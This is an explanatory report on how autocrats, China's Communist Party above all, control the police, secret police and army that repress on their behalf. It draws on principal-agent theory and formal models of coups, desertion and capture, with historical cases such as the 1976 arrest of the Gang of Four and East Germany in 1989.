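# The coercive agent dilemma: autocrats, their security forces and AI, with China as the main case

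## Who carries out repression in China and who commands them

The coercive agent dilemma is the problem that security forces strong enough to repress a ruler's opponents can also threaten the ruler. A coercive agent is any person or organization that uses or threatens force on the ruler's behalf, such as a police ministry, a secret police force or an army. No autocrat can repress opponents alone, so every autocrat has this problem in some form. China is a useful main case because the Communist Party, in power since 1949, has built unusual institutions to control the millions of people who keep order for it. Chinese police also use cameras, databases and AI on a large scale, so China is a good place to study whether machines can watch enforcers or take over part of their work.

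### Principals, agents and moral hazard

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Here the ruler is the principal and the enforcer is the agent. Suppose the leadership in Beijing tells a county police chief to prevent protests, and a year later the county reports none. The leadership cannot easily tell whether the chief did the job well, had a quiet year, or locked up petitioners illegally and left that out of the report.

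Moral hazard arises when a principal cannot fully observe or punish an agent's misconduct, which tempts the agent to keep the pay and rank while using the job for other ends. The term comes from insurance, where a homeowner whose insurer will pay for a fire has less reason to guard against one. Employers usually respond by watching more closely, paying for results or threatening punishment. A ruler has more trouble with all of these because the agents include the police, who normally watch and arrest wrongdoers. A company can call the police about an employee who steals, but a ruler needs somebody else to arrest a disloyal police chief.

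The chain of command also has more than one link. A provincial Party secretary is Beijing's agent and a principal to the officials below. A county Party secretary is likewise both agent and principal.

### The political-legal system

Most of China's domestic enforcers work in what the Party calls the political-legal system (*zhengfa*), which includes the police, state security, prosecutors, courts and justice administration. The Party leads them as one sector. In Chinese political shorthand, the agencies of law enforcement, intelligence and Party discipline are "the knife", the military is "the gun" and propaganda is "the pen", according to Asia Society's *Security* (2024), a guide to the institutions and their leaders.

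In 2021 Chen Yixin, then secretary general of the Party commission that oversees the sector, said it had nearly 2.7 million people. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, cites this figure in *The CCP's Domestic Security Taskmaster*, published in China Leadership Monitor. He thinks it probably excludes the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, because China has about 2 million uniformed police alone. By these figures, roughly three in four people in the sector are police officers, and the sector employs about one person for every 520 residents. Chen was counting participants in a political "education and rectification" campaign, so his figure is a fair estimate of the sector's size in 2021 but not an exact count of its employees.

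The Ministry of Public Security manages most of the police. Provincial departments sit below it, followed by city and county bureaus and then the neighbourhood stations where officers deal with the public. The police handle traffic, ordinary crime, riots and counterterrorism, and they run detention centres. According to Asia Society, the ministry also runs Qincheng Prison in Beijing, which holds the highest-level political prisoners, and its minister directs the bureau that guards the Vice President and many other leaders one rank below the top.

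The police include a small secret service, made up of the ministry's First Bureau and its counterparts in provinces, cities and counties. Its officers do "political security protection": they investigate dissidents, protest organisers, unregistered religious groups and foreign NGOs, and they recruit informants. Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, estimates from scattered local yearbooks that they make up 3 to 5 per cent of the police force. So few officers can do this work because they hand routine surveillance to ordinary police. In 1991, for example, the political unit in Panshi, a city in Jilin province, picked the officers responsible for political security in every police station, and all station officers had to take its training. Political repression in China therefore depends on the cooperation of many police officers who joined to do other work.

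The leadership created the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, in 1983 by merging the Party's investigation department with the police's counter-intelligence department. Its main work is espionage abroad and counter-intelligence at home. Pei says it plays a secondary role in domestic political spying, where it targets ethnic minorities and people with suspected foreign connections. Its work overlaps with that of the police, whose political units have also investigated foreign NGOs and foreign teachers. State security bureaus also recruit their own informants, so Beijing can in principle hear about the same target from both services.

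Prosecutors and courts turn an arrest into a sentence. The Supreme People's Procuratorate, the chief public prosecutor, can appeal against the verdicts of lower courts. The Supreme People's Court hears appeals from the whole country but cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional. Both answer formally to the National People's Congress, the legislature, and politically to the Party. The Ministry of Justice runs the other national prisons and regulates lawyers, but it has less political weight than the police or the intelligence service. In many countries a government learns about police abuse partly because judges throw out bad cases, but Chinese judges work under the same Party body that supervises the police.

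### What a political-legal committee does

That Party body is the political-legal committee. There is one at each level from the county up, and the one at the centre is called the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. The Party re-established the commission in 1980, reformers abolished it in 1988, and the leadership restored it after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. The heads of the agencies sit on it, and the minister of public security is its deputy secretary.

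The committees are small for bodies with so much authority. According to Pei's 2021 article in China Leadership Monitor, a typical county committee had about twenty staff in the late 2010s. The committee in Yuwangtai, a district of Kaifeng with 140,000 people, had six. An office that small cannot run police operations. Pei finds that the committees instead supervise and coordinate other agencies and vet the people who work in them.

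The central commission sets the domestic security agenda at a two-day conference around the turn of each year. Provinces hold their own conferences within about a month, followed by cities and then counties, and by the end of February every county government has its list of priorities. During the year the committees organise security around sensitive dates, track people the authorities regard as troublemakers, and oversee the building of camera networks. A work log from Futian, a district of Shenzhen, gives examples from late December 2015. The committee's office for stability maintenance, the state's work of preventing and suppressing protest and organised opposition, was monitoring food vendors who had lost money at a festival. It was also dealing with a group of army veterans who planned to help the victims of a landslide. The veterans had apparently done nothing wrong, but they drew the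 office's attention because they were organised.

Supervision means checking that the police, prosecutors and courts carry out the Party's agenda, and it extends to individual cases. The committees coordinate the handling of major legal disputes and look after the Party's interests in court proceedings.

Much of the committees' leverage comes from vetting. They screen appointments and promotions in the sector for political loyalty, so a handful of officials can influence a whole police bureau because its officers need their approval to rise. The committee's head also sits on the local Party standing committee, the small group that runs the county or city. Vetting is a limited cure for moral hazard because a screening office can look at an officer's record and associates but cannot observe what the officer would do in a future crisis, and ambitious officers know which answers to give.

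In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), about his book *The Sentinel State*, Pei says that no Soviet-bloc regime had anything like the committees, a specialised Party bureaucracy that oversees domestic security at all levels of the state. He links this to the way China divides surveillance among several security agencies, universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned firms, which keeps the secret police small but requires a lot of coordination. The contrast seems to me more persuasive about this coordination than about Party vetting, where it is too strong if Pei means to include it, since the Soviet Central Committee had an Administrative Organs Department that oversaw appointments in the KGB, the police and the courts.

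Another Party body, the Central National Security Commission, now ranks above the commission and has some of the same responsibilities. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, founded it in 2013 and chairs it. Pei wrote in 2021 that it played no active part in domestic security and had no local committees to carry out its policy. By 2024, Asia Society was reporting local versions in provinces, cities and counties. It is hard to tell from outside how the two commissions divide the work.

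### The army, the armed police and the inspectors

Three forces that matter to any police chief with ambitions lie outside the political-legal chain of command.

The People's Liberation Army takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. The army is the force of last resort at home, as in 1989, when troops cleared protesters from Tiananmen Square.

The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with riots and guards important sites, answers to the Central Military Commission. Pei nonetheless counts it in the political-legal sector, and its commander sits on the political-legal commission. Wang Ning, for example, took command in December 2014 and joined the commission a month later, according to yam News' *武警連3任司令員接連落馬！* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the fall of three successive commanders. The seat lets the commander coordinate with the police minister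 but does not let the minister give him orders, which is what matters to a leadership worried about its own police.

The Party sends discipline inspectors to deal with disloyal police chiefs. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates Party members for corruption and political disobedience. It shares its premises with the National Supervisory Commission, a state agency that the leadership created in 2018 to cover all public employees, whether or not they belong to the Party. Under the Supervision Law of that year, investigators can hold suspects, including security officials, for months without access to a lawyer, in a form of custody called *liuzhi*. They do not need permission from the police or the courts.

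The inspectors also benefit from the rank of their head, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven people at the top of the Party. The head of the political-legal commission sits only on the wider Politburo, so an inspector investigating a senior police officer has the more powerful patron. But the inspectors are agents too, and the leadership has to worry about how they use their own powers.

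### Dual leadership

A county police chief in China reports to the county's Party committee, which works largely through its political-legal committee. The chief also reports to the police bureau of the city above, which passes down instructions from the province and the ministry. Chinese officials call this dual leadership, and it works in much the same way at the city and provincial levels.

The balance between the two bosses varies by agency. According to Pei, a local state security bureau reports to both the state security organ above it and the local Party organisation. The two vet and appoint its leading officers together, but the higher organ has the main say over operations. Ordinary police depend more on the locality. Pei estimated in China Leadership Monitor that local governments cover about 85 per cent of China's spending on domestic security, so the money for police salaries,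 vehicles and cameras comes mostly from local budgets.

A county police chief answers to both the city police bureau and the county Party secretary, so one may notice misconduct that the other misses. A chief who takes bribes from local businesses might hide them from the bureau, which visits occasionally, but not from the secretary, who works down the street. But the secretary is also an agent, whose superiors judge him or her partly on stability, so when a protest breaks out, the secretary and the chief may both prefer that nobody higher up hears of it. The arrangement therefore works much better when the two bosses have different interests in what the chief is hiding than when one of them is helping to hide it.

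### Who holds the posts in December 2026

Xi Jinping heads both the military and civilian chains of command. On the military side, very few people stand between him and the troops. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported in late October that General Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, was the commission's only member besides Xi, and that Xi had purged two of the country's top generals. Zhang also has a post overseeing discipline within the military.

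Chen Wenqing, a Politburo member, heads the political-legal commission, and Yin Bai is its secretary general. Xinhua's *Senior CPC official stresses security cooperation with Germany* (2026) reports that both were in Berlin in November for talks on security cooperation. Chen has worked in nearly every part of the system. He started in local police bureaus, then led a provincial state security department and a provincial procuratorate, and helped run the discipline commission in the early years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign before becoming minister of state security.

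Wang Xiaohong is minister of public security and a member of the Party Secretariat, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese police chief meets Vietnamese counterpart* (2026). The Secretariat handles the leadership's daily business. Asia Society describes Wang as an ally of Xi.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and the source of the 2.7 million figure, once worked under Xi in Zhejiang province. In September 2026 he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In November, Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) carried a report that the ministry had set up a working group under Chen to obtain advanced chips, partly by helping Chinese companies smuggle them in.

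Zhang Jun became president of the Supreme People's Court in 2023, and Ying Yong became procurator-general the same year. Both attended the political-legal commission's plenary meeting on 2 November 2026, as did Wang Xiaohong, according to Xinhua's *陈文清主持召开中央政法委员会全体会议* (2026). Chen Wenqing chaired the meeting, which called for the Party's "absolute leadership" over political-legal work. Li Xi took over the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection in October 2022, and Liu Jinguo, a former deputy minister of public security, became director of the National Supervisory Commission in March 2023.

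## The argument that a force able to repress can overthrow

The Communist Party surrounds its police with inspectors, committees and a separately commanded army because it does not take their obedience for granted. The reasoning behind this caution is much older than the Party. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli warned rulers about mercenary captains: a poor one will lose the war, and a good one will seek power for himself. Political scientists who study armies call this the guardianship dilemma. Widened to cover anyone who uses force for a ruler, the argument goes like this:

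1. A ruler faces some threats that only organised force can defeat.
2. The people who wield that force can turn it on the ruler.
3. The ruler cannot verify their loyalty.
4. No outside authority will enforce promises between them and the ruler.
5. So a stronger force reduces the danger from outside the regime and raises the danger from inside it.

The fifth statement is the conclusion. The other four do not support it sufficiently, because they do not establish how quickly each danger changes as the force grows.

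### Do the premises hold?

Every autocrat needs some force. The political scientist Peter Feaver, introducing Sheena Greitens's work on secret police, says that dictators rank the threats they face and design their forces to suit. Many have no secret police, which *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) defines as an agency that uses both violence and intelligence work against political opponents and is independent of the other security services. Autocracies since 1950 have had one less than half the time. Read strictly, the definition would exclude the political security units inside China's ordinary police.

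Mehrl and colleagues also studied the 31 occasions between 1951 and 2018 when an autocracy set up a secret police. They used the LASSO, a statistical method that discards variables which add little to a prediction. Rulers tended to set up a secret police when they faced rival states or organised movements against the regime, or when a coup had recently succeeded in a neighbouring country. A coup attempt at home did not help to predict it. These rulers also had money and a good deal of personal power. So threats seem to drive rulers to build coercive forces, but the rulers who most need protection may be too weak to build them. The sample is small, and the method finds correlations rather than causes.

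There is some evidence that these forces reduce protest. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl 2024) studied 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010 and found less protest when a country had a secret police than when the same country did not. The difference was larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994. It is hard to rule out that some rulers set up a secret police just as protest was about to fall anyway. The paper also cites research on communist Poland that found more protest in communities exposed to secret police officers.

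Plenty of evidence supports the claim that armies can turn on the ruler. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) traces the danger to the concentration of weapons and training in one organisation. Coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). But a force equipped for repression is not always equipped for a coup. A police force with pistols, batons and cameras can keep a city quiet for years, yet would probably lose to a single armoured division.

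A larger army can also make a coup harder, because plotters have more units to win over or neutralise before someone reveals the plot. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that this might explain why the armies of the Soviet Union, North Korea and China have stayed out of politics. They set the idea aside as an exception because few countries have the population for such large armies, but it matters here because China is this report's main case.

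McMahon and Slantchev treat loyalty as a decision rather than a fixed trait, which partly explains why it is hard to verify. The same officer might defend the ruler in one situation and topple her in another. Vetting cannot establish what he would do in a crisis, because he may not know himself. A ruler can still make a decent guess if she knows what the officer has to gain, what his troops could achieve and what he thinks would happen after a coup, though the last is the hardest to find out.

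A ruler can promise good pensions and a general can promise to return to barracks after an emergency, but no court can enforce either promise. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni use this problem to explain why armies sometimes overthrow new democracies. They argue that an elected government no longer needs soldiers for repression, so soldiers don't believe its promise to keep paying them well. McMahon and Slantchev object that a government cannot disband its army overnight, and that it has good reason to keep paying soldiers who could still stage a coup. Promises can therefore hold without an enforcer as long as each side has something to fear from the other, though they are weakest when one side expects its power over the other to fade.

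### An illustration with invented numbers

Let *s* be the strength of the force, from 0 for no force to 1 for the strongest the ruler could build. Suppose the ruler's chance of survival is

[1 − 0.5(1 − *s*)] × [1 − 0.5*s*²].

As the force grows, the chance of surviving a popular revolt (the first bracket) rises from one half to one, while the chance of surviving a coup (the second bracket) falls from one to one half.

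| Strength | Survives a revolt | Survives a coup | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A ruler is safest with a force of middling strength, about 0.55. The ruler accepts some risk of revolt because making the force any stronger would add more danger than it removes.

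This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the strongest force had less than a 20 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler, instead of 50 per cent, the ruler should build the strongest force available. The result also depends on the squared term, which makes the coup risk rise slowly at first and steeply later. If the square root of *s* replaces *s*², even a small force is dangerous, further growth adds little danger, and the result reverses. Strengths of 0.3 and 0.6 then give 0.47 and 0.49, which are both worse than having no force at all.

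Strength here means what the force can do, which its budget may not reflect. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, use a formal model to show that when corruption in the security services worsens, higher spending can accompany a lower capacity to repress. A ruler who spends heavily on a corrupt police force may be no safer from the public and no more exposed to a coup.

The formula also assumes that the coup risk depends only on the strength of the force, not on the threat from outside the regime. If the public becomes angrier, so that a ruler with no force would fall with a probability of 90 per cent instead of 50, the best strength rises from 0.55 to 0.78. The coup risk at that strength doubles from about 15 to 30 per cent. This is the traditional view of the dilemma, in which greater threats force rulers to arm the people who may overthrow them.

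### McMahon and Slantchev's model

McMahon and Slantchev think the traditional view overlooks that a general who overthrows the ruler still has to face the ruler's enemies. When Malian soldiers deposed President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, they had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion that was still going on in the north.

The model has two players, a ruler ("she") and a general ("he"). The ruler picks a general and gives him an army, and he decides whether to attempt a coup. An enemy then arrives. The general must fight it if he stayed loyal or his coup succeeded. If the coup failed, the ruler fights the enemy without him.

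Let *S* be the army's effective strength, meaning its resources multiplied by the general's competence. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1 and the enemy has a strength of *T*. A coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the general beats the enemy with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, and death or prison is worth 0. His privileges under the present ruler are worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c* whether or not it works. His expected payoffs are:

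- if he stays loyal: *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*)
- if he attempts a coup: *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*

He stays loyal when the first is at least as large as the second, which happens when

*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

The enemy appears in both payoffs because the general has to survive it either way. As the enemy grows, the general gains less from a successful coup but loses just as much by attempting one. At some point the gain is no longer worth the loss. McMahon and Slantchev call this "circling the wagons".

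Their graphs use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30. With these values, when a general with an army of strength 4 faces an enemy of strength 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to him and a coup is worth 0.34, so he attempts the coup. When the same general, with the same army and grievances, faces an enemy of strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so he stays loyal.

The ruler anticipates this, so if both players know how strong the enemy is, she never gives the general an army that he would use against her, and no coup occurs. She picks her general from a group that does well under her rule, because its members have the least to gain from a change, and chooses the most competent one she can find. If that is not enough to keep him loyal, she gives him a smaller army than the enemy's strength requires.

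In the graphs, the general is 16 times as competent as the ruler. Against an enemy of strength 1, the ruler would like an army of strength 3, after allowing for its cost. But that army would revolt, so she stops at about 2.2, which lowers her chance of beating the enemy from 75 to 69 per cent. Against an enemy of strength 4, she wants an army of strength 4 and can safely have it. She has given the general a stronger army to meet a graver threat without adding to the risk of a coup, which contradicts the fifth statement of the argument. She is still worse off overall, because her chance of beating the stronger enemy is only 50 per cent.

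The historical evidence fits this fairly well but does not prove it. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis. They accept that there are other explanations, such as soldiers at the front having fewer chances to plot.

McMahon and Slantchev also tested their claim that rulers want able generals even after a threat has passed. Many scholars think dictators prefer loyal mediocrities, at least in peacetime. If so, Saddam Hussein should have got rid of his best commanders after the war with Iran ended in 1988. Of the 27 other members of the Iraqi high command in 1987 and 1988, 19 kept their posts or won promotion, and four could not be traced. The test covers only one country over a short period, and by the end of that period Saddam had invaded Kuwait and needed good generals again.

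A bigger limitation is that the game stops once someone has fought the enemy. A real ruler who wins is left with a strong army and nothing for it to fight, which is when the model would predict a coup. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge this and suggest that some rulers may prefer to keep a rivalry going.

### When the ruler and the general disagree about the threat

If rulers can always avoid coups by giving the military the right amount of force, coups need explaining. McMahon and Slantchev argue that they happen because the general often knows more about the enemy than the ruler does.

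Suppose the general knows whether the enemy's strength is 1 or 4, but the ruler does not. The ruler can choose an army of 2.2, which will stay loyal in both cases but has about a 35 per cent chance of beating a strong enemy, instead of 50. Or she can risk an army of nearly 4, which will stay loyal if the enemy is strong. If the enemy is weak, the general will attempt a coup, with about an 80 per cent chance of success.

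With these values, the ruler should gamble only if she is at least 96 per cent sure that the enemy is strong. Other values would change the cut-off, but the coup always happens when the ruler arms the general to meet a serious threat and he knows that the threat is not serious. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes from uncertainty about threats rather than their severity. They expect coups to be most likely after a long peace, when the ruler and the army have had no war to settle their disagreements.

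*Protecting the State* (McMahon, 2015) explains why asking the generals how serious a threat is may not help a ruler. Generals want money and freedom from interference, and a ruler who thinks the threat is modest will restrict both, so they have a reason to misreport it. The ruler knows this and may dismiss their warnings even when they are true. Many rulers set up other intelligence services as a check, but Egypt's President Nasser still went into the Six-Day War of 1967 with poor assessments. The ruler also cannot simply repair relations by giving the army more of what it wants, because the extra resources may make a coup worthwhile.

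### From armies to police

McMahon and Slantchev define an external threat as any threat from outside the government, so the term covers protesters as well as foreign armies, and the same equations apply to both. But whether the conclusion holds for a police force facing protesters depends on what the protesters want.

Protesters may go home once the ruler they hate is gone, whereas an invading army will usually keep coming after a change of government. In Egypt in February 2011, the generals pushed Hosni Mubarak out and most of the crowd in Tahrir Square dispersed. If a coup makes the threat disappear, the general's payoff from attempting one is *S*/(*S* + 1) − *c*. With an army of strength 4, that payoff is 0.50 however large the protests are, while the value of staying loyal falls from 0.20 to 0.125 as the threat rises from 1 to 4. Larger protests then make a coup more tempting, which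 is the opposite of McMahon and Slantchev's result.

So the result should apply best when protesters want to bring down the whole regime. If a Chinese police chief seized power during a movement against Party rule, he would still face that movement and might expect it to put him on trial. If the protesters only wanted a different leader, he would have much less reason to defend the present one. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that enforcers can also stand aside, and argues that only radical movements that threaten the whole elite make a competent army loyal.

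Choulis and colleagues note that armies play little part in daily repression, which ordinary and secret police carry out. Few police forces could hold a capital against the army, so the model's chance of a successful coup should be low for them, but they can misuse their position in other ways. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model security agencies instead of armies and study the dangers of political influence and corruption.

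The gap in knowledge between a ruler and her agents is probably wider with police than with soldiers. A ruler can count a neighbour's tanks from satellite photographs, but most of what she knows about discontent comes from the people she pays to suppress it. In China, local officials often have reason to play it down. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, this should lead Beijing to underestimate the threat and end up with police who are loyal but unprepared. A police ministry that wants a bigger budget has reason to exaggerate discontent, and if the leadership believes the ministry, Beijing may build a much stronger force than the real level of discontent requires.

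### Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma

The dictator's dilemma is a different problem with a similar name. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) argues that a dictator can command almost anything except knowledge of what people really think. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks understood music. The more people fear a ruler, the more they flatter him and the less he learns. Wintrobe concludes that a more powerful dictator therefore has more reason to be afraid.

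Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, tested this conclusion with a model. In the model, repression makes it easier for the ruler to mobilise his security forces against a challenge, and it makes unhappy citizens more likely to pretend that they support him. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular, and that a popular ruler always gets cheers. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers one time in ten, a cheering crowd raises the chance that he is popular to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers nine times in ten, the same crowd raises it only to 43 per cent, so the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheers.

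The ruler can then mobilise his forces, which takes resources and may be unnecessary, or trust the cheers and risk losing power. Gehlbach and colleagues find that the dilemma disappears when repression is light, because the opposition also believes the cheers and does not challenge him. When repression is very heavy, mobilising takes so few resources that he does it anyway. At levels in between, a ruler who was already likely to be unpopular trusts the cheers and sometimes loses power. So Wintrobe was right about the loss of information, but it does not follow that a more repressive ruler is always less secure.

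Wintrobe's problem is that the ruler does not know what his subjects think, while the coercive agent dilemma is about what his enforcers will do. A ruler could have one problem without the other. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model he has only the first, because once he mobilises his forces they always obey and he always survives.

Each problem can make the other worse. Fear silences police officers as well as the public, so a harsh ruler may know as little about his enforcers as about his subjects. He also relies on those enforcers to tell him how angry the public is, so they know more about it than he does, and in McMahon and Slantchev's model that advantage leads to coups. More informers do not necessarily help. Choulis and colleagues cite a figure of about 450,000 informers for Romania's secret police in 1989. That December, Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest expecting applause,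 but the crowd jeered. Part of his army soon changed sides, and he was dead within four days of the speech.

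## Coup, desertion and capture: three ways enforcers fail a ruler

Ceauşescu's soldiers did the most damage when they stopped defending him. A model that lets a general choose only between loyalty and a coup leaves this out, and it also leaves out the police chief who serves the same ruler for twenty years and robs him throughout. Enforcers can fail a ruler in three ways:

- A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove the ruler. It counts whether or not it succeeds.
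- Desertion is enforcers' refusal or failure to defend the ruler when ordered, without seizing power themselves.
- Capture is enforcers' use of their position to extract money or influence policy while leaving the ruler in place.

The same enforcers can move from one kind of failure to another within days. Egypt's generals announced at the end of January 2011 that they would not use force against the protesters, which was desertion. Eleven days later they staged a coup, taking over the government though the constitution gave them no right to.

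The distinction matters because a cure for one failure often makes another worse. A ruler who fears a coup might lock up the capital garrison's ammunition and stop its officers from meeting. This hinders plotters, but it also hinders loyal officers who have to face a crowd at short notice, and they may desert because they expect to lose. A ruler who fears desertion might promote officers whom the public hates. They will probably fight for him, since any other government would imprison them, but they also know that he cannot easily replace them, so they can demand a great deal of money and influence. A ruler who lets his generals steal so that they have no reason to plot is accepting capture to avoid a coup.

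### The arrests of October 1976

The People's Republic came closest to a coup four weeks after Mao Zedong's death on 9 September 1976. Hua Guofeng, the premier and the Party's first vice chairman, faced four rivals in the Politburo who had risen during the Cultural Revolution. They were Mao's widow Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Wang Hongwen and Yao Wenyuan, and their opponents called them the "Gang of Four". Hua allied with Ye Jianying, the defence minister, and Wang Dongxing, who controlled Unit 8341, the troops that guarded the top leaders.

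On the evening of 6 October, Hua called Zhang and Wang Hongwen to a meeting in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, supposedly to discuss an edition of Mao's works. Guards seized each man as he arrived. They then arrested Yao and detained Jiang at her residence. The rest of the Politburo met that night, approved the arrests and made Hua chairman of the Party. The group's allies in Shanghai had a large armed militia, but it was a thousand kilometres away and never fought.

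The arrests were carried out like a coup, with two of the four remaining members of the Politburo Standing Committee having the other two arrested without a vote. They do not quite fit the definition above, because Hua outranked all four of the people he arrested and came out of it with more power. If Zhang and Wang Hongwen had used the same guards to arrest Hua, people would call it a coup.

Hua was also minister of public security and could have used the national police, but he used the bodyguards. A police ministry has far more people than a guard unit, but many people handle its orders, and any of them might warn the target. The guards were already armed and inside the compound, and they knew where the leaders lived and when they met. Removing a top leader depends more on access and secrecy than on numbers. This gives the Party good reason to keep the top leaders' protection out of the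 police minister's control. The Central Guard Bureau, which protects them today, works under the Party's General Office instead.

The guards' help increased the political power of their commander, Wang Dongxing. He became a vice chairman of the Party in 1977, and Deng Xiaoping's allies took until early 1980 to force him out.

### Paine's model of desertion

In Paine's model, a force facing an uprising can fight, stand aside or stage a coup. Its choice depends heavily on how it expects to fare under the next government. A professional army often survives a change of regime with its ranks and pensions intact, because the new rulers need an army too. A force Paine calls personalist, whose officers are chosen for their ties to the ruler, expects to lose everything when he falls.

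A simplified version shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that the force defeats the uprising if it fights, *v* the value it puts on keeping the present ruler, and *a* the value of its position after he has gone. If it fights and loses, it gets nothing. (Paine's full model lets it keep a part of *a*.) Then:

- fighting for the ruler is worth *p* × *v*
- standing aside is worth *a*

The force fights when *v* is at least *a*/*p*. The ruler does not know *v* when he builds the force, and any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The force therefore fights with probability 1 − *a*/*p*, and the ruler survives with probability *p* − *a*.

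Suppose a professional army would defeat the uprising 80 per cent of the time and a personalist force 50 per cent of the time. The personalist force has an *a* of zero, so it always fights, and the ruler has a 50 per cent chance of survival. If the professionals expect a decent future under the next government, with an *a* of 0.4, they fight only half the time and the ruler's chance is 40 per cent, so he is better off with the less capable personalist force. If the uprising would destroy the whole elite, so that *a* is only 0.1, the professionals fight seven times in eight and his chance with them rises to 70 per cent. This is Paine's exception for radical movements, and it is why he thinks rulers put competence first only in narrow circumstances.

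A stronger uprising can make professionals the ruler's better choice even as it makes them less loyal. When *a* is 0.3, the ruler has a 50 per cent chance of defeating the uprising with either force. Suppose the uprising then grows until the professionals would win 60 per cent of the time if they fought, and the personalists 20 per cent. The professionals now fight half the time instead of five times in eight, but they still give the ruler a 30 per cent chance, compared with 20 per cent from the personalists.

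McMahon and Slantchev found that a stronger threat makes a general more loyal. The two results are consistent if officers can either plot or stand aside, because a stronger uprising deters only the plotting. For example, if seizing and keeping power is worth 0.4 to disloyal officers against a weak uprising and 0.24 against a strong one, and standing aside is worth 0.3 in both cases, they will plot against the ruler when the uprising is weak and abandon him when it is strong. The ruler could easily mistake the end of the plotting for loyalty.

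Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*, which draws on Lisa Blaydes's history of Saddam Hussein's rule, describes how Iraq's regular army grew from roughly 50,000 people in 1968 to almost a million in 1988. After the defeat in Kuwait in 1991, retreating soldiers mutinied and joined uprisings that nearly brought Saddam down. The Republican Guard, which had much more to lose from his fall, put the uprisings down. Saddam then recruited more of his officers from around his home town of Tikrit, which made the army more loyal but less ready for war. Enforcers who expect no future under another government can be very dependable, as Iran's security forces were when they fired on protesters in January 2026.

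### East Germany in 1989

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, should have been dependable for the same reason. Its officers had spied on their neighbours for forty years and could expect little from a new government. It was also the world's largest secret police relative to population. On 8 October 1989 the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and the minister for state security, Erich Mielke, ordered it to carry out "Plan X", a plan to arrest a large number of people and hold them indefinitely during a state of emergency. Local Stasi offices ignored the order to begin the arrests, according to a history by John Koehler that Dragu and Gieczewski cite. The next evening about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. Honecker lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

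Dragu and Gieczewski blame corruption and other internal problems for the Stasi's failure. I doubt these were the main cause. Police had beaten and arrested demonstrators in East Berlin and Dresden only days earlier, so the security forces could still repress people, and at least some of them were willing to. But their chance of winning had fallen. Moscow had made it fairly clear that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks, and the crowds were growing every week. In the simplified model, an officer with a poor future under a new government (an *a* of 0.1) fights seven times in eight when the regime has an 80 per cent chance of winning, but only half the time when that chance falls to 20 per cent. Officers who expect to lose also have a reason to avoid making new enemies. Many of the marchers were asking for reform and chanting against violence, so standing aside may have looked safer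 than it would have with a vengeful crowd.

The claim about Plan X rests on one second-hand account. Party leaders in Leipzig and Berlin also hesitated, so it is hard to tell officers who refused orders from those who never received a clear one.

China had its own case of desertion a few months earlier, in May 1989, when Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. He made no attempt to take power. His superiors replaced him, and his army entered the city under other officers. A court martial later sent him to prison for five years. A regime can survive one general's refusal if the next officer obeys. In East Germany many local offices held back together, and Honecker had nobody to replace them with. Paine treats the force as a single decision-maker, so his model cannot explain why refusal stops with one man in one country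 and spreads in another. Officers probably look at what their colleagues are doing, and punishing the first refusal quickly may prevent others.

### Svolik on the price of repression

Soldiers can profit from a crisis without deserting, and in many dictatorships they have used their importance to bargain with the ruler. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, starts from the fact that only the army can defeat a mass, organised and potentially violent opposition. The army knows this, so it demands more autonomy and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the ruler breaks the bargain.

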